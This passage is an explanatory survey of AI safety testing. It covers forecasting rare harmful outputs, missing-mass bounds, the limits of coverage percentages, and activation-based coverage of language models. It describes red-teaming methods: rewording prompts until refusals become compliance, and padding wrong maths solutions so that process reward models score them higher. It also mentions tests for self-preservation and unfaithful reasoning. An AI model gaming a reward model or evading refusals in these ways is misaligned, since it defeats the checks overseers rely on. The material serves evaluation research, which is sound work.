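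Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Their forecasts of the probability of one specific harmful output were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

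The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually helpful, but some of its forecasts are useless. It did better with more test data. When it used 900 test requests to forecast the risk over 90,000, it came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. It was also fairly cautious, underestimating the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

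In a more realistic version, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each one contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average.

The combined risk across many inputs matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 inputs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 test requests.

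All these forecasts assume that the test inputs and the real inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

### Later tests of the extrapolation

Later work shows that the forecast can fail even when that assumption holds. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

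Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The forecaster then extends a line fitted to ordinary prompts, but the worst result comes from an attack that lies far above that line. They argue that if common inputs carry little information about the rare ones, no forecaster fitted only to common inputs can predict the rare results.

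The paper proposes training the model so that its worst results fall closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The paper acknowledges that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse guide to what people care about.

Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They had a model write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated the elicitation probabilities. Using a random 30% of the rewordings as a test set, they accurately predicted the worst results in the held-out 70%. But practically every request had rewordings in both sets, so the test set was unlikely to lack an entire kind of input. The held-out set was also only a little more than twice as large as the test set, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated to sets up to 900 times as large.

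Their more useful contribution may be a way to measure the probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the model would require. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe version. This requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models.

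### Estimating what the sample has missed

A random sample can also provide evidence about kinds of failure that it doesn't contain. The total probability of these unseen kinds is called the missing mass. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on such estimates while trying to break German ciphers in the Second World War, as Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2013), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, recount. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, by the sample size:

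M ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 failures at random and sorts them into kinds, and 80 of them are the only example of their kind. The estimate is 80/1,000, so about 8% of future failures would be of a kind the team hasn't seen. This works because each of the 1,000 failures was equally likely to have come last, and those 80 would have been new to the team if they had.

The estimate can be quite far off in a sample of this size. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true missing mass exceeds the estimate by no more than

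(1 + √2) × √(log(4/δ) / n),

whatever the distribution of kinds. For 1,000 failures and 95% confidence this comes to about 16 percentage points, so the missing mass could be as high as 24%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 255,000 failures.

This bound holds for a sample size chosen in advance. A team would probably check the estimate during testing and stop when it looks low enough, which makes it more likely to stop on an estimate that is low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid however often the team checks. In that paper, the missing mass is the chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure, taken over all sessions and not just failed ones.

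The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the team wants the chance that a session reveals a new kind of failure to be below 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1, gains 5% after every session without a new kind of failure, and loses 45% after every session with one. If the true chance is 10% or more, the game doesn't favour the gambler, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The team can stop when the gambler reaches $20, which would take 62 sessions in a row from the start without a new kind of failure. Early in testing, almost every failure is new and the gambler loses most of the money. The full method therefore averages over gamblers who start at different times and bet different amounts.

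Li, Hays and colleagues tried this approach on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A judge model described the failures, and the team grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. Their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That guarantee is weak for so much testing, since only about a fifth of the sessions had been candidates for failure. The bound also doesn't account for severity, so an unseen failure could be anything from a formatting error to a deleted database.

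The missing mass depends on how finely testers divide failures into kinds, much as a coverage percentage depends on how they define the cells. If the 538 kinds had been broader, fewer failures would have counted as new and testing could have stopped sooner. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable movement sensors. They started with 14 activities, such as walking, then divided them by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, which produced 78 states. The share of probability in states with little data rose with each refinement. In a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

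### Uses that past conversations don't contain

Critics can object that old conversations show only what people did with old models. Users may ask a more capable model for things they never tried before, and new tools create new kinds of requests. For example, conversations from before an assistant could make payments can't show it paying the wrong person. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from successive versions of one product and are not evidence that the method works after a sudden change in what a model can do.

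Testers can correct for some changes in use by reweighting the sample. If they know that legal questions will be twice as common next year, they can give each legal question in the sample twice the weight. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their bound to this case, provided the testers know the size of the change. But reweighting can't correct for a use absent from the sample, because there are no examples to weight.

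Even familiar uses shift over time. In the OpenAI study, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's release than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation within a release. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to sample.

Developers have these conversations, but outside evaluators usually don't. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but much less reliable than the main results. A company launching its first product has no conversations either, so it would have to begin with public data or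 a small trial.

Some harms are also too rare to appear reliably in a sample of practical size. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues still consider adversarial tests crucial for such cases. They also suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, but this requires predicting which conversations those are.

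## The case that coverage percentages say little about open-ended systems

Sceptics argue that a high coverage percentage does not protect against rare disasters in an open-ended system, even though a grid can include situations too rare to appear in any practical sample. They say the percentage depends mostly on the grid somebody chose, and that a failure as bad as any the testers found could remain even when the percentage is very high.

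The simplest version of the argument is that a language model has too many possible inputs to test more than a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A message of 20 tokens, or about 15 words, can then take (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ forms. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ messages, which would take the same computer about 3,000 years to test. Real conversations often run to thousands of tokens, so the number of possible inputs is far larger.

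Nobody reports coverage against a denominator like that, so every published percentage refers to a much smaller grid, and the choice of grid can greatly affect the result. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, computes "overall coverage" as the geometric mean of five percentages, one of which is the share of intended language models that the team has tried with the agent. If a team has tried only two of four intended models but scores 100% on the other four measures, its overall coverage is 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. The team can raise this to 100% by deciding not to support the two untried models.

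Engineers can test collision systems despite their huge number of inputs, so a large number of inputs alone doesn't rule out testing. The argument also depends on the claim that a system may respond quite differently to untested messages than to tested ones in the same cell.

### Counting neurons or analysing the agent's program

One could avoid choosing a grid by counting parts of the model, since their number is fixed. In its classic form, neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold at least once during the tests. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried several versions of this measure on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the test inputs, as it should. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless random noise, so the measure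 mostly reflected whether an input was new. Using coverage to guide the search for attacks increased the number that succeeded by less than 5%. These models are small by current standards, and the calculation takes more computing power for larger ones.

Mathematics also limits how far analysis can replace tests for agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an agent that can write and run any program. Such an agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. This agent is unsafe exactly when the first program finishes, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish. A complete table of safe and unsafe inputs exists for any maximum input length, but Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can produce these tables for every length.

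Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but it remains PSPACE-complete, so no known method of answering it stays practical as the problem grows. Franco and Gershenson also report that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so full coverage of each agent would not fully cover the group.

These results rule out a method that works for every agent, but they don't stop a developer from building an agent that is easy to analyse, such as the shop's refund agent. They are therefore a better argument for restricting agents than for giving up on coverage.

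### Why more tests do not make a benchmark general

Sceptics also doubt that any collection of tests can represent a general ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare such collections to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book, which is supposed to show everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things found on a wall, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

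Their examples are ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers often treated success on these as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. But 45% of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States and only about 1% from China. GLUE's designers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds such as licensing.

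Raji and colleagues argue that even a very large benchmark can't support a claim about general ability, because it is still a finite set of particular tasks that somebody chose for some purpose. They would use benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks. To learn about broader behaviour, they suggest audits, adversarial tests, error analysis and systematically designed test suites. Their objection is to claims of generality, so it wouldn't apply to a statement such as "we tested 34 of the 36 kinds of refund request" unless somebody presented it as a measure of how well the agent understands customers.

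### Benchmarks that predict more than they contain

Raji and colleagues make an argument about what benchmarks mean but do not measure how well results carry over to other tasks. Later research measured this, with mixed results. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticism but points out that rankings of image models carry over surprisingly well. Researchers built a dataset of noisy web images to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, trained the leading models of the ImageNet era on it, and found the same ranking, though the accuracy figures did not carry over. Rankings are less stable on benchmarks that combine many language tasks, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.

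Language models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found a similar factor in other data but concluded that it is mostly a proxy for model size. Either way, the factor describes differences between models. A larger model can score better in nearly every area and still fail badly in one. Safety scores may not share this pattern, since the model rankings from four agent safety benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

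The best reply to Raji and colleagues is probably ADeLe, a method that predicts success on individual tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, including ones for logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. A language model rates each task's demands on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The tested model's results on 16,108 rated tasks are then used to profile its abilities on the same scales. If a task demands level 4 on a scale where the model reaches only level 2, the method predicts failure. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that these predictions are about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

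ADeLe challenges the sceptics because it predicts a lot from relatively few tests. Its eighteen scales with six levels each make 6¹⁸ cells, or about 100 trillion, and its 16,108 tasks can occupy at most one in six billion of them. The predictions still work because difficulty follows a fairly regular pattern across the scales. A test suite can therefore support useful predictions while covering a tiny percentage of the cells, which is another reason not to judge it by that percentage.

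ADeLe doesn't answer the worry about rare disasters, though. At 88% accuracy, 12% of its predictions are wrong, and the accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models succeed (always predicting success is 80% accurate for a model that succeeds 80% of the time). ADeLe also predicts only whether a model can do a task, not how much harm a failure would cause or whether a capable model will misbehave.

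### Visited, exploited and proven cells

The most precise version of the sceptical case comes from research on process reward models. These models score each step of a solution's reasoning, and developers use them to choose between solutions or to train other models. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, looked for ways to fool them. They took correct solutions to maths problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and checked whether some further edit raised the overall score. The severity of an attack is the size of the increase, on a scale from 0 to 1.

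One edit worked particularly well on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model that scores each step of a solution. If the overall score is the average of the step scores, an attacker can raise it by padding a wrong solution with fluent sentences that appear to check it. For example, adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.7 raises the overall score to 0.8. Using the lowest step score blocks this, because extra steps can't raise a minimum. In attacks on 107 solutions, 44 edits succeeded with the average and one with the minimum.

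Shihab and Afrin divided the attacks into 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five levels of strength, and used quality-diversity search to fill them. They point out that people use "coverage" to mean three different things.

| Kind of cell | When it counts | What a high share means |
|---|---|---|
| Visited | The search has scored at least one valid attack there | The testers looked widely |
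| Exploited | The search has found an attack that works | The model fails in many ways |
| Proven | Somebody has shown, after repairs, that no attack in the cell can exceed a stated severity | The damage is limited in those cells |

A visited cell may have held up only because the search was short. Shihab and Afrin's third category is much more demanding because it requires an upper limit on every possible attack in the cell, including attacks nobody has tried. The refund tool's 36 cells come close to this standard, but none of the cells in Shihab and Afrin's tests of real models meets it. After repairing a model, they attacked it again from scratch, which gives evidence but not proof.

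The share of exploited cells doesn't measure severity either. The search found working attacks in 10 of Qwen's 25 cells, or 40%, and the strongest raised the score by 0.294. A second model had working attacks in all 25 cells, but none raised its score by more than 0.005. The second model looks more than twice as vulnerable by this measure, although its worst failure is about sixty times smaller.

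### Why a covered fraction cannot bound the worst cell

Shihab and Afrin prove that no general rule links the percentage of cells proven safe to a similar percentage reduction in the worst remaining failure. If a team proves 90% of its cells safe, for example, the worst remaining failure need not have shrunk by about 90%.

If every cell in a grid starts with a severity of 1, and the team repairs some cells perfectly without doing harm elsewhere, the severity of those cells drops to 0. But the worst severity in the grid stays at 1 until every cell is repaired, so it is the same after 99 repairs out of 100 as after 50. No covered fraction below 100% can therefore guarantee that the worst cell is any better than before.

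The proof uses an artificial grid, and it doesn't imply that tests usually miss the worst cell. A team that searches hard where it expects trouble may well find that cell first. But the reassurance then comes from the team's knowledge of where the danger lies, not from the coverage percentage.

Shihab and Afrin simulated a less extreme grid of 24 × 24 = 576 cells. They gave it a few smooth peaks of high severity, a little random noise and many harmless cells. The worst cell had a severity of 1. A search moved between neighbouring cells, and they counted every cell it reached as repaired to a severity of 0.0167. The last column below shows the severity that would remain if it fell in proportion to coverage.

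| Search steps | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity | If severity fell in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the search repaired more than 150 cells but not the worst one. At 96%, a cell with a severity of 0.62 was still unrepaired, ten times what the proportional rule predicts. The last unrepaired cell had a severity of 0.15. Because the simulation uses assigned severities, it illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence about any real model. A different arrangement of peaks would give different numbers.

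All of Shihab and Afrin's experiments on real models concern process reward models, but their proposition does not depend on facts about these models or about language. It holds for any grid, including a matrix of attack types, a set of topics and personas, or the 76,416 cells of the aircraft study.

### What the fraction does bound

The same paper proves that coverage can limit the average severity and the share of bad cells. Let ρ be the fraction of cells with a proven limit, ε that limit, and U the highest severity that any other cell can have after the repairs. Then

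average severity ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × U,

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can be worse than ε. The worst cell can be as bad as the larger of ε and U.

Suppose a team has repaired 95% of its cells to a severity of at most 0.02 and knows only that the severity of the rest is at most 1. The average severity is then at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069, and no more than 5% of the cells are worse than 0.02, but the worst case can still be 1. If the team could show that the remaining cells never exceed 0.3, the average would be at most 0.034 and the worst case at most 0.3. The worst-case limit falls only because the team has learned more about the cells outside the covered set.

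This average counts every cell equally, although some cells receive more requests than others. If the unrepaired 5% of cells receive 40% of the requests, the bound on the average per request is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.412. Shihab and Afrin give a weighted version of their bound, but to use it the team must know each cell's share of requests, and its estimates may be wrong. In a related result, Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if the inputs that trigger a failure are rare in testing but common in use, no analysis of a limited number of test results can reliably estimate the risk in use.

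Whether an average is good enough depends on the harm. A shop whose agent sometimes refunds the wrong item can estimate the yearly cost and set money aside. But giving one capable person complete instructions for a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, and a low average over millions of other conversations wouldn't compensate for it. People who dismiss coverage percentages usually have this kind of catastrophic harm in mind, while defenders can fairly point out that much of ordinary quality control relies on averages.

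Shihab and Afrin repaired the Qwen model by training it on attacks they had found, which improved the average more than the worst case. They attacked 54 new problems before and after the repair, and repeated the repair three times.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a working attack | 8 of 54 | 2 to 4 of 54 |
| Average severity | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Worst severity found | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |

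The average fell by 57% or more in each run, while the worst attack kept more than half of its original strength. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few problems. The grid doesn't seem to have helped with the repair, since training on randomly chosen attacks worked at least as well. Random search also found working attacks in 48% of cells, compared with 40% for quality-diversity search. This isn't surprising with only 25 cells, and guided search may have an advantage only on larger grids.

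### What a worst-case guarantee would need

Shihab and Afrin also prove that coverage can limit the worst case if two further conditions hold. Severity has to change slowly as one moves away from a tested input, and every possible input has to lie near a tested one. If L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance (the Lipschitz constant), r is the greatest distance from any input to its nearest test (the covering radius), and every tested input has a severity of at most ε, then

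worst severity ≤ ε + L × r.

For example, suppose engineers test a collision system at every 30 feet of relative altitude, with everything else fixed. Every encounter is then within 15 feet of a test. If all tests have a severity of at most 0.02, and severity changes by at most 0.001 per foot, the worst case is at most 0.02 + 0.001 × 15 = 0.035. Halving the spacing would lower this bound to 0.0275. People hope for similarly steady improvement when they add tests to raise a coverage percentage.

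This formula doesn't include the number of covered cells, and Shihab and Afrin show the effect with rough estimates for their 25 cells. They treat two different kinds of edit as one unit apart and use 0.46 for L, the steepest change they observed. Checking the top five cells gives a limit of 0.48, and so does checking 10, 15 or 20, because some kind of edit is still a full unit from anything checked. The limit falls to 0.02 only when all 25 are checked. They stress that even this limit isn't guaranteed, since the true L may be larger and the 25 cells don't cover everything somebody could write.

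Nobody has met the two conditions for free text. The first difficulty is defining distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the usual definition doesn't apply directly to text and describes edit distance as a substitute. Edit distance counts the characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is mathematically sound but a poor guide to meaning, since "Do not delete the backup" and "Do now delete the backup" differ by a single letter.

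With edit distance, a single pair of messages anywhere in the input space can make the guarantee worthless. If a model safely refuses one message (severity 0) and gives a fully harmful answer (severity 1) to another that differs by one character, then L is at least 1. Edit distances are whole numbers, so r is also at least 1 unless the team has tested every possible message. The formula's upper bound on the worst severity is then at least 1, which is already the maximum possible severity.

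Models can change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two models that each refused more than 95% of a set of harmful prompts. Human reviewers confirmed 19 cases in which automatically varying a prompt turned a refusal into compliance. These cases contradicted six of the nine safety claims that the tests covered.

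Researchers can build models that respond more smoothly, but so far only with serious drawbacks. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) presents a training method that keeps L at 1 or below for edit distance. The method works for classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories, but not for models that write free text. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) deals with transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and measures distance between the numbers that represent the text. The researchers had to modify self-attention, a standard component of transformers, because it has no overall limit on how sharply it can respond. Their model with L below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, versus 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same size. To match the ordinary model, they had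 to let the limit on L rise to 10²⁶⁴.

The value of 10²⁶⁴ for L is only an upper limit, and the model's internal values suggested that its output changes far less sharply in practice. But a guarantee has to use a proven limit, and with L that large, every possible input would have to be almost identical to a tested one.

Even if a model were perfectly smooth, testers would still need a test close to every possible input. Suppose one test could stand for every 20-token message that differs from it in up to five tokens. Each test would then represent about 10²⁹ messages, and covering all 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages would still take more than 10⁷⁰ tests. Measuring distance by meaning might require far fewer tests, but testers would have to show that no message falls outside the tested regions.

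Safety requirements may make smoothness harder to achieve. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) studied a simple mathematical model in which a controller steers a system towards a goal. They proved that the best controller can change much more sharply from one task to the next when it must also withstand disturbances. They then trained a small language model to imitate either a safe or an unsafe agent on office tasks. It imitated both about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks it imitated the safe agent considerably less well than the unsafe one. These results concern how behaviour varies between tasks, which isn't quite the L in the formula, and a larger model might do better. They still suggest that testers should be more careful about extrapolating safe behaviour than competence.

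For free text, the closest thing to a proven cell currently covers a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to prove limits on a model's harmfulness for a given prompt by working through part of the tree of possible replies. Extending the method to distributions of prompts is still future work.

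## Whether one test can stand for similar inputs

Nobody can prove that a whole cell of free text is safe, so testers run one or a few prompts from it and assume the rest would give the same result. If that assumption is wrong, a coverage percentage provides little evidence about untested inputs.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls a group of inputs, or cell, homogeneous if the program either handles every input in it correctly or fails on every one. One test of a homogeneous cell is enough. If a cell mixes successes and failures, a test may pass only because the tester happened to pick an input that works.

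Testers can't simply aim for homogeneous cells. Suppose a program takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. A tester puts equilateral triangles in one cell and isosceles triangles in another, tries one of each, and gets the right answers. But the program may still call a few isosceles triangles equilateral. To make the isosceles cell homogeneous, the tester would have to separate those triangles from the rest, which requires already knowing about the fault. Hamlet and Taylor show that constructing perfect cells amounts to proving the program correct, which would make testing unnecessary.

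### When dividing the inputs helps

With imperfect cells, one can still ask whether one test per cell finds failures more often than the same number of random tests. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, give a formula for each. If a share θ of all inputs fail, the chance that n random tests find at least one failure is

P_random = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the tester divides the inputs into k cells, a share θᵢ of the inputs in cell i fail, and nᵢ of the tests are random draws from that cell, the chance is

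P_cells = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ.

Each factor in the product is the chance that the tests in one cell miss every failure in that cell. The table applies both formulas to a program with 1,000 possible inputs, ten cells and ten tests.

| Cells | Failing inputs | One test per cell | Ten random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 100 inputs | 10, one in each cell | 9.6% | 9.6% |
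| Ten of 100 inputs | 10, all in one cell | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| One of 910 inputs, nine of 10 | 10, all in the large cell | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Ten of 100 inputs | 100, filling one cell | 100% | 65.1% |

When the failures are spread evenly, θ and every θᵢ equal 1%, so both formulas give 1 − 0.99¹⁰ and dividing the inputs makes no difference. Dividing them barely helps even when all ten failures are in one cell, because the other 90 inputs in that cell work. If one cell is much larger than the others, dividing the inputs lowers the chance of finding a failure, since nine of the ten tests go to cells that contain only 9% of the inputs and none of the failures. Dividing the inputs is clearly better only when a cell consists entirely of failures.

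Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng proved in 1991 that dividing the inputs into cells of equal size, and running the same number of tests in each, is always at least as likely to find a failure as random testing. It is no more likely if the failures are evenly spread across the cells, because the product of several numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so the chance of missing every failure is highest when all cells have the same failure rate. For cells of different sizes, Chen and colleagues recommend allocating tests in proportion to size. Under certain conditions, this is the only allocation that is sure to do at least as well as random testing wherever the failures are.

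Simulations by Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos had already suggested in 1984 that dividing the inputs was only marginally more effective than random testing. They concluded that random testing probably finds faults with less work if choosing the cells is laborious. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much work the analysis can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

These guarantees are hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows the size of a cell such as "requests for help with fraud". Testers could use the cell's share of real conversations instead. By that measure, a benchmark with 1,000 prompts for every hazard, such as AILuminate, gives rare hazards far more tests per conversation than common ones. That may be wise if the rare hazards are worse, but the guarantees no longer apply.

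Hamlet and Taylor also distinguish tests that look for failures from tests that build confidence. Testing narrow cells around a suspected weakness is a good way to find failures, and they consider dividing the inputs the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to turn up at random. But after a team has fixed the faults it found, passing the same tests gives little reason for confidence. To be confident in how a system will behave in daily use, the team needs tests that resemble that use. This supports using a grid to direct a search more than using the percentage of cells covered as evidence of safety.

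### How much similar prompts differ

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's format could considerably change a language model's score. Gupta and colleagues cite this research as a reason not to directly compare scores from their test generator, Bloom, with those from existing benchmarks.

Part of such a change can come from the scoring. If a program accepts only the letter "B", it will mark "The answer is B" as wrong. A format that encourages full sentences then lowers the score, even though just as many answers are correct. A model judge can avoid this problem but may add other variation. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times each, Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a lot, particularly in tests of self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. If a judge gives a transcript 6 the first time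 and 8 the second, the transcript moves from below Bloom's threshold of 7 to above it, even though the tested model's behaviour is the same.

The neuron coverage study by Ren and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how often a small edit changes a model's output. They made 10,000 variants of 1,000 texts through random edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or changing a tense. The model classified 1,589 of the variants (16%) differently from the original texts. If a cell consisted of a text and its edited versions, a test of the original would be misleading for about one version in six. The figure could be quite different for a current chatbot, because the study used older models trained to sort texts into a few categories. Some of the edits may also have changed the meaning enough to justify a different answer.

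Gupta and colleagues tested newer models in longer conversations. They ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times and compared the scores for the behaviour under test. Scores were stable for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never brought out the behaviour. They varied widely for scenarios with average scores in the middle of the scale, because small differences in the conversation could change the result.

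A scale from 1 to 10 makes part of this pattern unavoidable. Five whole-number scores can average 9.8 only if four are 10 and one is 9. Five scores that average 6 could all be 6, or they could be 1, 1, 8, 10 and 10. The more informative finding is therefore that scores varied within the scenarios with middling averages, even though the model could have shown the behaviour mildly every time.

The team then made five slightly altered versions of each of ten scenarios and found the same pattern. Because results vary by chance even when a scenario is repeated unchanged, the pattern alone doesn't show how much the alterations mattered. Measuring their effect would require running every version several times and checking whether results differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version.

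Scenarios with intermediate failure rates are the main problem for a tester who runs each scenario only once. The table shows how often a scenario would look safe, assuming its runs are independent.

| Share of runs that show the behaviour | Chance that one run looks safe | Chance that five runs all look safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.001% |

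Repeating a test five times will usually expose a scenario that fails half the time, but not one that fails one time in 100. A scenario that passes all five runs may still be unsafe, because five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

A cell can be useful even if its members behave differently, as long as the team estimates a failure rate for the cell instead of treating one test as representative. Bloom's overall rates were fairly stable when Gupta and colleagues regenerated whole test suites from the same seed, because differences between individual conversations tend to average out. But estimating a rate takes many tests per cell, and the team still has to decide which scenarios belong together.

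### Cells made from the model's internal activity

If wording is a poor guide to which inputs a model treats alike, testers can group inputs by the activity they cause inside the model. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to do this for language models, proposes nine measures of internal coverage. Four concern attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another, three concern neurons, and two concern the model's uncertainty about the next word. To measure coverage of uncertainty, for example, *LeCov* divides its range into sections and counts a section as covered once the model's uncertainty falls within it at any point in a reply.

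They first checked whether more varied tests increase coverage. They built sets of 1,000 tests for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, starting from one or more categories of question. The share of neurons that were among the most active in their layer on at least one test rose from 19% with one category to 32% with all categories.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most of a model's neurons have little to do with safety, so counting all of them mixes useful signals with noise. They therefore look only at activity related to harmful requests. Their simplest criterion works as follows:

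1. Choose 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of a benchmark. These form the calibration set.
2. Run the prompts through the model and record its hidden states, the numbers that represent a prompt inside the network, at four of its middle layers.
3. At each layer, use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to select 64 directions.
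4. For every prompt x in the test suite, take its hidden state h(x), subtract the calibration average μ, and measure how far the result extends along each direction vⱼ: fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ).
5. Count a direction as covered if at least one test prompt scores above 5 on it, and divide the number of covered directions by 64. Average the result over the four layers.

Some directions have a recognisable meaning. In one model, the prompts that scored highest on the first direction were mostly about deception, and those that scored highest on the fourth were about weapons. A request for a tutorial on manipulating stock prices activated 14 of the 64 directions, which would give 22% coverage. If a second prompt activated ten directions, six of them new, coverage would rise to 20/64, or 31%. A third prompt that activated only directions already covered would not raise coverage further.

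RACC's five other criteria count directions that are among a prompt's two strongest, levels of intensity along each direction, pairs of directions that are active together, clusters of similar prompts, and clusters that contain an unusual prompt. In one example, the prompt that added most to pair coverage activated 24 of the 64 directions and so covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs, or 14%. The prompt was a question about how the model would protect user data from hackers, which sounds harmless, so a prompt that adds a lot of coverage isn't necessarily a dangerous request.

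This design provides limited evidence that one test can stand for others, because it assumes that a model responds similarly to reworded prompts. Wei and colleagues consider such prompts redundant and require that adding them not raise coverage. However, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* found that varying a harmful prompt can turn a refusal into compliance.

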